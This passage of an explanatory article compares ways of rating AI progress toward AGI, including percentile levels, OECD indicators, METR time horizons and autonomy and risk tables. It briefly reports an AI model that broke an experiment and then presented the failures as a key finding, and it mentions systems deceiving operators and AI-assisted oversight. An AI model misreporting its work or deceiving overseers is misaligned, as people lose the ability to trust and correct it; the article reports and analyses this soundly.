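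Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, uses a standard close to the grid's. His *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and rates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as "almost" there. With one prompt, Fable turned a small keyboard with light-up keys into a game console and wrote six games for it. Asked for a business that would need 20 minutes of Mollick's time a month, it screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to build a demonstration of the best one. Mollick would have been impressed by this plan from a team of MBA students, but he stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

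These demonstrations are informative, but Mollick chose the tasks and judged the results himself, and no experts did the same tasks for comparison. An MBA team is also an easier standard to meet than the experts in his definition.

| Source of the verdict | Is it AGI? | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Emerging AGI only | Median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks |
| Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, 2026 | Yes | Breadth and depth like a person's, with imperfections |
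| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Not yet | Median human on most cognitive tasks |
| Agüera y Arcas, 2026 | Yes, since the first large language models | Breadth |
| DeepMind Institute, 2026 | Near | All cognitive capabilities of the human brain |
| Mollick, 2026 | Almost | Most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer |

### Famous proofs and rejected charts

The best results of late 2026 are in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He released it on 20 November (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November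 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the AI Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

No person had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years, so on that one task the result is better than anyone's. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) records that Alpöge guided the work and said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore belongs partly to a team of a person and a machine. It also covers only one task, or one kind of task, while the rating depends on performance across most tasks.

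ARC-AGI-3 uses interactive puzzles without instructions to test how a system handles unfamiliar tasks. When the puzzles came out in March 2026, people could solve all of them and the leading models scored under 1 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard setup and 100 per cent with one adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the 100 per cent score, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent with the standard setup, which puts it ahead of Astra's standard score but behind its score with the adapted setup.

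Results on ordinary professional work are much weaker. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning experiments. Its staff graded the results by hand against the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100 per cent means that Epoch could leave the task to the AI. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported scores of 82 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 65 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models met the standard on any task.

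A careful beginner might avoid some of the mistakes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so severely that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow.

The result of zero tasks is partly due to how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task that AI learns to do, the best models will always fail what is left. The scores also can't be converted to percentiles, because they compare models with a fixed standard instead of a range of people. Many skilled researchers might also score below 100 per cent on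 a first draft.

### How the same evidence leads to different levels

The choice of tasks can make the same model look excellent or poor. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 per cent of its comparisons with professionals in GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio, its work was as good as the professional's on only 6.3 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that figure and 15.8 per cent for Fable 5. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index first came out.

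The limits that connect win rates to percentiles put GPT-5.5 at or above about the 70th percentile of the professionals on GDPval. On the freelance projects it can't be above about the 13th, because a system that usually matched more than 12.6 per cent of the freelancers would have a success rate above 6.3 per cent. Fable 5 can't be above the 32nd on those projects. GPT-5.5 is therefore Emerging on the freelance projects and at least Competent on GDPval, though the two tests differ in their judging and software as well as their tasks.

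Which model ranks first also depends on the tasks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's overall index of benchmark results with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

Changing the comparison group can have a similar effect. In Epoch's November test, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but not as well as Epoch expects an employee to.

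A rough example shows how these choices affect an overall level. It takes one published result from a leading model in each of five fields. The five results do not all come from one system, and the memory result is from 2025, so the example illustrates the method and does not rate any model.

| Field | Result | Compared with skilled adults | Compared with all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Competent or higher | Competent or higher |
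| Office documents | 84.9% wins or ties | Competent or higher | Competent or higher |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | 70.3% or 100% | Emerging or Competent, depending on setup | The same |
| Freelance projects | 15.8% as good as a professional's | Emerging | Probably Competent |
| Storing long-term memories | No points for GPT-5 | Emerging | Emerging |

The freelance result improves in the last column because most adults can't animate a video or design a building to a client's standard. The puzzle ratings depend on the assumption that a typical person would score above 70.3 per cent. This is uncertain because every puzzle can be solved by some people, but not necessarily by everyone.

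The overall level then depends on the comparison group, the puzzle setup and the share of fields required:

| Comparison group | Puzzle setup | Fields at Competent or higher | Level if more than half must pass | Level if 80% must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled adults | Standard | 2 of 5 | Emerging | Emerging |
| Skilled adults | Adapted | 3 of 5 | Competent | Emerging |
| All adults | Standard | 3 of 5 | Competent | Emerging |
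| All adults | Adapted | 4 of 5 | Competent | Competent |

If testers added programming and competition mathematics, and the system was Competent at both, the first row would become 4 of 7, enough for Competent under the majority rule.

### Looking for tasks that rule a level out

Morris and colleagues offer a quicker way to show that a system has not reached a general level, which is to find tasks that people can typically do but the system can't do adequately. This doesn't require a complete list of tasks or hundreds of volunteers.

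Learning on the job is probably the best candidate for an ability that Competent AGI requires and current systems lack. A new employee learns colleagues' names, remembers last week's corrections and gradually gets better at the work. GPT-5 got no points for storing long-term memories in 2025, and Hassabis told CMSWire that researchers had not yet worked out how to make a model itself change over time. A system can partly make up for this by taking notes and rereading them, which the Levels allow because they are based only on results. A fair test would give a system and some new employees the same job for a month, then compare how much each had improved. If the system clearly improved less, it would be hard to call it Competent AGI, because *Levels of AGI* treats the ability to learn new skills as a prerequisite for generality.

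Noticing one's own bad work is a weaker candidate. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course in a fun way. Its first version was accurate but joyless, and its second was a childish game about ringing bells. It didn't notice such problems until he pointed them out, though it then corrected them within minutes. Hong found that models also preferred their own output to better human work. But people often misjudge their own work too, so testers would have to show that typical people do better.

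Computer chores may provide other examples. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its failures would count as examples if most office workers could complete the same tasks. Epoch's research tasks fit the rule less well, because most people can't plan an AI experiment either.

The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles show a problem with the rule. Astra fails some puzzles that people can solve with the standard setup, but none with the adapted setup. As with DALL-E 2, the fourth principle (potential) supports the higher score, while the fifth (real-life use) supports the lower one because few users will build a special setup for each new problem.

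Taken literally, the rule is also too strict. A blind person can't do many tasks that people typically can, but is still generally intelligent. And since Morris and colleagues don't expect a pass mark of 100 per cent, one failure can't be enough. There have to be many failures, or a failure at something essential, such as learning. On that reading, the evidence favours rating the public systems of late 2026 as Emerging when they are compared with skilled adults, though the case is much closer when they are compared with the median person.

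### Which disagreements are about facts

If Legg and Brockman both use OpenAI's definition, they appear to disagree about a fact, namely whether Astra can outperform people at most economically valuable work. The results on the freelance projects and Epoch's tasks support Legg's view, although the freelance figures are for other models and both tests cover a small part of the economy. Legg's forecast for 2028 and the DeepMind Institute's expectation that the remaining gaps will close soon are also factual claims, which can be checked later.

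Agüera y Arcas disagrees with Morris and colleagues about the scale, namely whether breadth is enough for AGI. Further tests of the 2023 chatbots couldn't settle that. Hassabis and the Nature comment differ in a similar way over whether AGI has to match humanity's best or a capable individual. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't settle their dispute, because the Nature comment doesn't require such feats and Hassabis requires every other human ability as well.

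Other disputes involve both. Goertzel's complaint that Astra lacks a creative spark is partly factual, since judges could compare its ideas with people's without knowing which were which. But testers would first have to agree on how original an idea must be and whether to compare Astra with typical adults or with inventors.

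## Scales that do not rank AI by percentile

Many of the difficulties with the Levels of AGI come from defining a level by rank among skilled people. Other scales define levels by the role a system can fill, a written description of an ability, the difficulty or length of the tasks it can do, or what the best people and groups can achieve. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades of generality count domains, and risk tiers are based on the harm a system could do. None of these scales requires test scores from hundreds of skilled volunteers, but most still refer to people in some way.

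### OpenAI's five roles

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-level scale for tracking its progress.

| Level | Name | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Hold a conversation |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate who has no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Act for a user over several days |
| 4 | Innovators | Come up with new inventions |
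| 5 | Organisations | Do the work of a whole organisation |

OpenAI placed its own technology at Level 1, close to Level 2. The scale is easy to understand, and nobody has to decide which adults count as skilled. Like the SAE levels of driving automation, it describes the role a machine plays. But OpenAI's levels are supposed to be successive stages of progress, whereas SAE International warns that its level numbers are only names.

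The order of those steps is doubtful. Many taxi companies and grocery shops run without anyone who has a doctorate, so a system might do the work of an organisation (Level 5) without reasoning at Level 2. AI hasn't clearly followed the order either. By late 2026 Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which sounds like the work of an Innovator, but Fable 5, another Anthropic model, had matched professionals on only a small share of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, a weak result for an Agent. If a system has to pass every lower level first, its rating can leave out achievements like the proof. Otherwise, a Level 4 rating doesn't show whether the system meets Levels 2 and 3.

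The roles are also vague. An innovation could be a new recipe or a new branch of physics, and an organisation could be a small shop or a national health service. The reported scale has no tests or pass marks, so people who agree about what a system can do could still disagree by several levels about where it belongs.

No level marks the point where a system equals a person, either. Level 5 requires more than any individual can do, and even a Level 2 system would work faster than the person with the doctorate and cover more subjects.

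### The OECD's written descriptions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that also runs the PISA school tests, describes its levels in more detail. Its AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, cover nine human abilities with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as the retrieval in Google Search. At Level 5, AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates the best systems of November 2024 as follows:

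| Ability | Level | What systems at that level can do |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Reliably understand and produce meaning, and process text, speech and images |
| Creativity | 3 | Produce valuable work that differs significantly from their training data |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Generalise to new situations, but not learn in real time |
| Vision | 3 | Cope with some variation in lighting and in an object's appearance |
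| Social interaction | 2 | Detect emotions from tone and context, and adapt slightly to experience |
| Problem solving | 2 | Handle complex professional problems framed in conventional terms |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Monitor their own understanding and make informed guesses |
| Manipulation | 2 | Handle objects of various shapes in controlled settings, without time limits |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Do short, simple tasks in mostly static surroundings |

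According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts worked on the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them. They used formal tests where these existed, along with competitions and studies of individual systems, and filled the gaps with their own judgement. Using judgement lets them rate abilities such as social interaction, which have few formal tests and could not get a percentile. The descriptions also show what AI systems still lack. To reach Level 4 for knowledge, for example, a system would have to keep learning through its interactions with the world.

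But the experts' judgement can decide the level. The *Overview* requires a system to have "most aspects" of a level's description, while *Constructing a framework* says that AI at a given level can reproduce all of them. On the language scale, the models of 2024 reasoned poorly, invented facts and couldn't learn as they went along, but the experts put them at Level 3 because they met most of the other requirements. If the experts had required all of them, the models would have stayed at Level 2. The word "most" causes the same problem in the Levels of AGI.

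The nine ratings also describe the state of the art, which may come from a different system for each ability, so nobody can combine them into one level for any particular system. Creativity, for example, is at Level 3 because of AlphaZero's surprising strategies in board games, while language models are typically at Level 2.

A level also doesn't mean the same thing on every scale. On the knowledge scale, AI doesn't have to stop inventing facts until Level 5, but on the metacognition scale it has to evaluate its knowledge critically at Level 3. The OECD acknowledges that it may need to harmonise the scales. It also says its experts put past achievements at the lower levels and unsolved problems at the upper ones, which is partly why every rating was 2 or 3.

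The OECD criticises the top level of Morris and colleagues' scale, "outperforms 100% of humans", as abstract and hard to measure. The criticism is fair, because no sample of people could establish that a system outperforms everyone. But it would also be hard to show that a system meets the OECD's own standard of reproducing every aspect of human creativity. The OECD's comparisons with people are no more precise either, since some of its scales refer to average performance and others to experts.

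The OECD suggests Level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. Two of the scales concern robots, so a system that works only through a screen could not meet this benchmark, however capable it was. Morris and colleagues excluded physical tasks from their levels to avoid this problem.

The OECD planned to update its ratings for the first time in early 2026 but does not appear to have published new ones. Its newer work compares the nine indicators with what different occupations require. It finds that AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work, and is furthest from meeting those of jobs that depend on judgement in context, understanding other people and taking responsibility. The public ratings predate most reasoning models and the agents of 2025, so the rating of 2 for problem solving is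 a poor guide to systems that now prove famous theorems.

### Rating the task instead of the system

The OECD needs a panel of experts to rate each new generation of AI. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) automates much of this work by rating test questions and then working out a system's level from its answers.

1. Write a rubric for each of 18 kinds of demand that a question can make, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of natural science. The rubric describes what each level of demand looks like, from 0 upwards.
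2. Give a language model, GPT-4o, the rubric and a question, and have it rate how much the question demands.
3. Repeat this for every rubric and question, so that each question has a profile. A question about the capital of France, for example, might get a 1 for one kind of knowledge and a 0 for mathematical reasoning.
4. Give the questions to an AI system. For each kind of demand, find the level at which it succeeds about half the time. That is its ability.

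Ratings from different benchmarks are then on the same scale, unlike raw scores such as 80 per cent on one test and 60 per cent on another. The profiles can also show that a supposed test of reasoning mostly requires knowledge. They also help predict results on new questions, because a system with a reasoning ability of 3 will probably fail a question that requires 5. Testers can avoid the ceiling of a fixed exam by adding more demanding questions.

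The ratings can also make testing cheaper. *Scales++* (2025) uses ratings from 0 to 5 on 16 of the dimensions to select small sets of questions that can stand in for whole benchmarks.

The scale's weak point is its rater, GPT-4o, which has to judge the difficulty of questions it may not be able to answer. A stronger model might rate the same questions differently, which could change a system's level even if its answers stayed the same.

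People also return when someone asks what a level means. Romero and colleagues, who build on scales of this kind, want each level to correspond to the share of the world's population that would succeed, using the formula

share who succeed = B^(−L)

Here L is the level and B is a constant estimated from human test results. If B were 10, one person in 1,000 could do a Level 3 task and one in 100,000 could do a Level 5 task. A system that could just manage Level 3 would be at about the 99.9th percentile of the world's population for that ability. The level is therefore a percentile in another form, though it uses the same comparison group for every task.

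The upper levels would be especially hard to check, since a random sample of 100,000 people would contain on average only one person who could do a Level 5 task. Romero and colleagues instead use language models to estimate the share of people who can do a task, but an error of one percentage point would be much larger than the difference between one person in 1,000 and one in 100,000. Without estimates of these shares, a rubric can put tasks in order, but "Level 4" has no fixed relation to what people can do.

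### How long a task takes a person

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses working time as its measure of difficulty. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it would complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Pay skilled people to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can, and average the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, use estimates.
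2. Have the model attempt each task six times.
3. Fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
4. Find the time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve can be written as

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If β is 1, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of eight hours has an 80 per cent horizon of two hours, since 1/(1 + 2/8) = 0.8. The formula has the same form as item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of a question's difficulty.

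A few people per task are enough to calculate an average time, but calculating a percentile takes many more because it depends on how widely scores vary. Hours are also easy to understand and have no upper limit, so the measure can keep rising after a model passes the median professional.

The time horizon is still easy to misread. An eight-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

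METR's time horizons also depend on the comparison group. The human testers work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, have about five years' experience on average, and mostly attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they start each task without any background on it, like a new employee or a freelancer. People who already know the project would usually finish sooner, so the same model would have a shorter horizon if METR timed them instead.

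The bigger problem is the choice of tasks. Most of METR's tasks are self-contained technical work that a computer can score. METR found that horizons in other fields grew similarly but differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. An estimate from early 2026 based on WeirdML, another set of machine-learning tasks, gave horizons almost four times as long as METR's. A time horizon is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task set, just as a percentile is hard to interpret without knowing the comparison group.

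Long tasks are also expensive to time. METR (2026) reported in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In May it warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. At the typical wages in *GDPval*, one attempt at a 40-hour task would cost about $2,100. Three attempts at each of 100 such tasks would cost over $600,000, and some people would fail or give up.

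Equal multiples of time aren't equal steps in difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming equal steps. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's hours show more about distance than a percentile does, but a steady rise in the horizon can still reflect uneven progress.

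METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time METR found for 2019 to 2025.

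Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A person might take less time to judge an argument than to write a week's worth of code, so human time seems to be a poor guide to difficulty across different kinds of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

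### The best people, and groups of them

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines its milestones by the best people in a field or by whether a company still needs its staff. Its forecasting model of December 2025 uses these five:

| Milestone | Standard |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Can replace all the coders at a leading AI project |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Can fully automate AI research |
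| Superintelligent AI researcher | As far above the project's best researcher as twice the gap between the best and the median researcher |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | As far above the best people as twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first two milestones avoid sampling skilled adults, because a company can see whether its work would suffer without its coders. The third and fifth address another weakness of percentiles, which can't show how far a system is ahead of everyone. In chess, if the median professional had an Elo rating of 2500, Magnus Carlsen's 2804 would be 304 points higher. The superintelligent standard would then be twice that gap above Carlsen's rating, or 3412. Stockfish, at about 3650, would exceed it if engine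 and human ratings were directly comparable.

Most work has no equivalent of Elo. Researchers could measure how many experiments someone completes, how often other people cite the results, or how important the discoveries are, and "twice the gap" would mean something different under each measure. The first three milestones also concern only AI research, so a system could reach all of them and still be poor at law or languages. This focus suits forecasts of how AI might speed up its own development, but it makes the milestones a poor measure of generality.

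Genewein and colleagues go further and define superintelligence by comparison with tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years with 2010 technology, which amounts to at least 100,000 working years on one problem. They chose a group roughly as large as a whole research field or a big corporation, partly because a superintelligence might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and comparing all those copies with one person would set the standard too low. The group's result is the best it could achieve, whether through one brilliant member or a well-chosen team, so adding people can't lower it.

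This bar leaves room for progress above the best individual, where Levels of AGI has only one level. But nobody can measure how well a coordinated group of people would do. For a few problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, past attempts are a rough substitute, but the mathematicians who made them weren't a coordinated group, and most worked on other things as well. A superintelligence would also have to beat such groups at virtually everything.

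Genewein and colleagues don't think they need an exact threshold, because they see intelligence as a continuum. They base this on the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure that involves no people:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the system, μ is a task, V is how well the system is expected to do at the task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. The sum covers every task a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of length halves a task's weight, so simpler tasks count for more.

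The score completely solves the problem of the comparison group, but no general method can calculate K, and most of the tasks would interest no one. Genewein and colleagues mention limiting the sum to tasks of current or future human interest, but someone would then have to choose the tasks, as with any other scale.

Their two labels also leave a wide gap. A system at expert level across a broad range of tasks, but no higher, would be somewhere between AGI and superintelligence. Within that gap, a system could move from Competent to Expert to Exceptional on the Levels of AGI.

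### Scoring the definitions

With so many standards available, Aguilera Briones tries to judge which of them would let independent evaluators agree on whether a system is AGI. The framework marks definitions as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- Testability: does the definition lead to a test with a reproducible result?
- Generality: does it require breadth that nobody can narrow after seeing the results?
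- Autonomy: does it say whether the system must act independently?
- Comparison standard: does it specify precisely whom or what the system must match?
- Stability: do results remain comparable over time?

There is no total score. The marks rest on sources from 2024 and 2025:

| Definition | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
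| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| François Chollet's learning efficiency, tested with ARC-AGI puzzles | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Better than people at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The Levels of AGI get a high mark for autonomy because they put it on a separate scale and explain its role. A definition under which autonomy didn't matter could score equally well, since the criterion only requires a clear position. The partial mark for testability is also fair, because Morris and colleagues described a benchmark but didn't build one. For stability, they published their revisions but set no procedure for future changes to the levels or the tests.

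The comparison standard deserves its partial mark because Morris and colleagues do not specify who counts as skilled. Aguilera Briones gives a different reason, that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail, but Morris and colleagues state that link exactly.

Some of the other marks look generous. Hendrycks and colleagues get a high mark for testability although they have no fixed set of questions. Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, gets a high mark for comparing AI with an ordinary person facing a new puzzle, but "ordinary person" is hardly more precise than "skilled adult". The human average on an earlier set of those puzzles depended heavily on how many attempts people got.

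The last row is unfair in a different way. Aguilera Briones assembled its definition from common claims, then marked it down for not specifying tasks or a comparison group. No organisation had proposed the definition, so there was nobody to specify them.

The criteria also favour definitions that can settle whether AGI has arrived, which matters when a contract or law depends on the answer. Morris and colleagues wanted to describe the path to AGI, and a forecaster or a company tracking progress might accept less precision. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that the criteria would need different weights for other purposes.

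A more serious omission is validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Aguilera Briones notes that a test designed for people may measure something else in a machine, but no criterion lowers a definition's mark for this. A definition based on a precise, stable and broad set of meaningless tests could therefore score very well. One person also chose the definitions, wrote the rules and gave the marks. Aguilera Briones says other evaluators need to try the rules before anyone can know whether they would agree.

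A separate audit records who wrote each definition, who benefits from the ratings it produces, and who can certify or revise it. Google DeepMind wrote the Levels of AGI and has an interest in how its own models are rated, and no outside body certifies the ratings. The same concern applies to OpenAI's five roles. The OECD doesn't sell AI models, but its member governments may have interests in the ratings.

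Aguilera Briones doesn't score the OECD indicators or METR's time horizon. Under the same rules, the OECD indicators would probably score well on generality but less well on testability, since experts fill the gaps between tests. The time horizon would probably score well on testability, at least for tasks short enough to time, but badly on generality, because most of its tasks are technical.

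## What the levels are used for

Morris and colleagues created the levels to help settle arguments about whether a system is AGI, and to help people assess risks, write regulations and decide how much independence to give a system. For decisions about independence, they added a second scale that describes how a person and an AI system share a task.

### Six levels of autonomy

- 0, No AI: a person does everything
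- 1, AI as a Tool: a person controls the task and uses AI for routine parts of it
- 2, AI as a Consultant: AI does a substantial part, but only when someone asks
- 3, AI as a Collaborator: a person and an AI system set goals and work together as equals
- 4, AI as an Expert: AI leads, while a person gives guidance or does smaller parts
- 5, AI as an Agent: AI works with full autonomy

The word "Expert" means different things on the two scales. Grammarly is Expert at its narrow task on the capability grid, but on the other scale someone who corrects an essay with a grammar checker is using AI as a Tool.

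For each level of autonomy, Morris and colleagues list examples, the capability that "unlocks" it, and the risks it introduces. Two of the six rows are as follows:

| Autonomy | Examples | Capability that unlocks it | New risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: AI as a Consultant | Summarising documents; speeding up programming; recommending most of someone's entertainment | Possible with Competent narrow AI; likely with Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust; radicalisation; targeted manipulation |
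| 5: AI as an Agent | Autonomous personal assistants ("not yet unlocked") | Likely with Exceptional AGI or ASI | Misalignment; concentration of power |

A capability level "unlocks" a role if people could, or probably will, use a system at that level successfully in that role. Misalignment means a system acts against its developers' intentions.

A narrow system needs a higher level than a general one to be used as a Consultant. Morris and colleagues explain that general systems tend to be uneven, so an Emerging one may be Competent or even Expert at some tasks, and people can give it more independence on those tasks.

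An AI system's capability does not determine how much autonomy it has, because designers and users still have a choice. Even when fully self-driving cars are common, people may choose to drive for fun, to learn, to take a driving test, or because extreme weather makes the sensors unreliable.

Whether a system should work alone also depends on the cost of its mistakes. Suppose a system makes an error in 1 per cent of its transactions, and a person can catch every error by checking each transaction for $5. If an error costs $50, the expected loss without checks is only 50 cents per transaction, so it makes sense to let the system work alone. If an error costs $10,000, the expected loss from the same system is $100 per transaction, and the checks are worth paying for.

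### Agents before Exceptional AGI

AI agents were in wide use by 2026, and some could finish programming jobs that take a person a week, although the public systems behind them were probably only Emerging when compared with skilled adults. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, has a reporting rule for internal models that do "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Yet Morris and colleagues had tied full autonomy to Exceptional AGI, three levels above Emerging, and their September 2025 revision still described it as "not yet unlocked".

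The conflict is partly about definitions. Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous agent behaves as people intend without constant oversight and knows when to consult them. Many agents work alone for hours, but a person still sets the goal and reviews the result, which is closer to AI as an Expert. Classifying them that way only partly resolves the conflict with the prediction, because the table ties that role to Expert AGI, or possibly to narrow AI at the Exceptional level.

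Uneven ability explains more of the conflict. Programming is one of AI's strongest skills, so a company can give a system a lot of freedom when it programs, whatever its overall level. But if people grant autonomy task by task, a system's overall level is a poor guide to how much autonomy it will have.

The table predicts when people will use agents successfully, but companies can also release agents before they are reliable. An unreliable agent with access to a company's files can delete the wrong ones long before anyone builds Exceptional AGI.

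### Which risks come with which level

Morris and colleagues also link risks directly to the capability levels.

| Capability | Main risks |
|---|---|
| Emerging AGI, Competent AGI and all narrow AI | Accidental or malicious misuse by people; tasks done wrongly |
| Expert AGI | Economic disruption and job losses |
| Exceptional AGI and ASI | Extreme risks, such as a system that deceives its operators to reach a badly specified goal |

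Some risks should shrink as others grow, since an Expert system makes fewer mistakes. Morris and colleagues also worry that if AI advances through the levels faster than diplomats and regulators can respond, the first country with ASI could gain a large military advantage. They present the mapping as a starting point and call for a more complete analysis.

The link between Expert AGI and job losses is doubtful, because an employer doesn't need a system that beats 90 per cent of professionals. Suppose an accountant spends half the day on tax questions and half on chasing missing paperwork. A system at the 97th percentile on tax questions and the 10th on paperwork would still leave the accountant with the paperwork to do. A system at the 55th percentile on both is only Competent, but it could take over the whole job if it cost less than the accountant.

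In their 2026 paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that a system with a Competent floor and the right peaks could replace workers in some sectors before anyone builds Expert AGI. They expect very uneven systems to complement people, who would do the work that AI does badly. A more even system might have little effect on jobs until it became cheaper than people, and then replace them quickly. These are hypotheses, but they give good reason to doubt that job losses will begin only at Level 3. Rapid social change may come as early as Competent AGI, according to the original grid's caption.

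Uneven abilities also complicate the extreme risks. Planning a biological attack takes reasoning, specialist knowledge and practical planning, so one serious weakness could stop a system that is excellent at the rest, unless a malicious person supplied the missing ability. A system that is much stronger in AI research than in other areas could also help to build more capable successors. Morris and colleagues recognise this danger, but still consider large effects less likely while a system's weakest abilities are at the Emerging level.

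### A safety plan for Level 4

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses the levels to set the scope of Google DeepMind's research on preventing severe harm to humanity. It chose Exceptional AGI as the level of capability to consider, and introduced that name in place of "Virtuoso" five months before the Levels paper adopted it. Legg and Dafoe worked on both papers.

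The plan covers chatbots, agents, systems that reason at length, and some ideas that people can't easily understand without help. It doesn't yet cover goal drift, in which a system's aims change as it reasons and learns during use, or the new dangers that superintelligence might bring.

Shah and colleagues postpone these problems because researchers have little evidence about them and might prepare for the wrong thing. They also expect AI's abilities to grow without large, sudden jumps, as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. If so, researchers should see the postponed risks coming.

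The limit also suits the plan's main method of oversight, in which AI helps people check AI. For example, two copies of a model can show a human judge flaws in each other's answers. Shah and colleagues think such methods can work on a system moderately more capable than its overseers, even if they would fail on a superintelligence.

None of this requires an exact rating. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that different harms depend on different abilities, so no single level marks the point where danger begins. They chose Level 4 "for illustrative purposes" and want companies to be able to introduce the protections quickly at any time. To prevent misuse, they recommend testing for specific dangerous abilities and adding safeguards when a model reaches a set score, whatever its general level.

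### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

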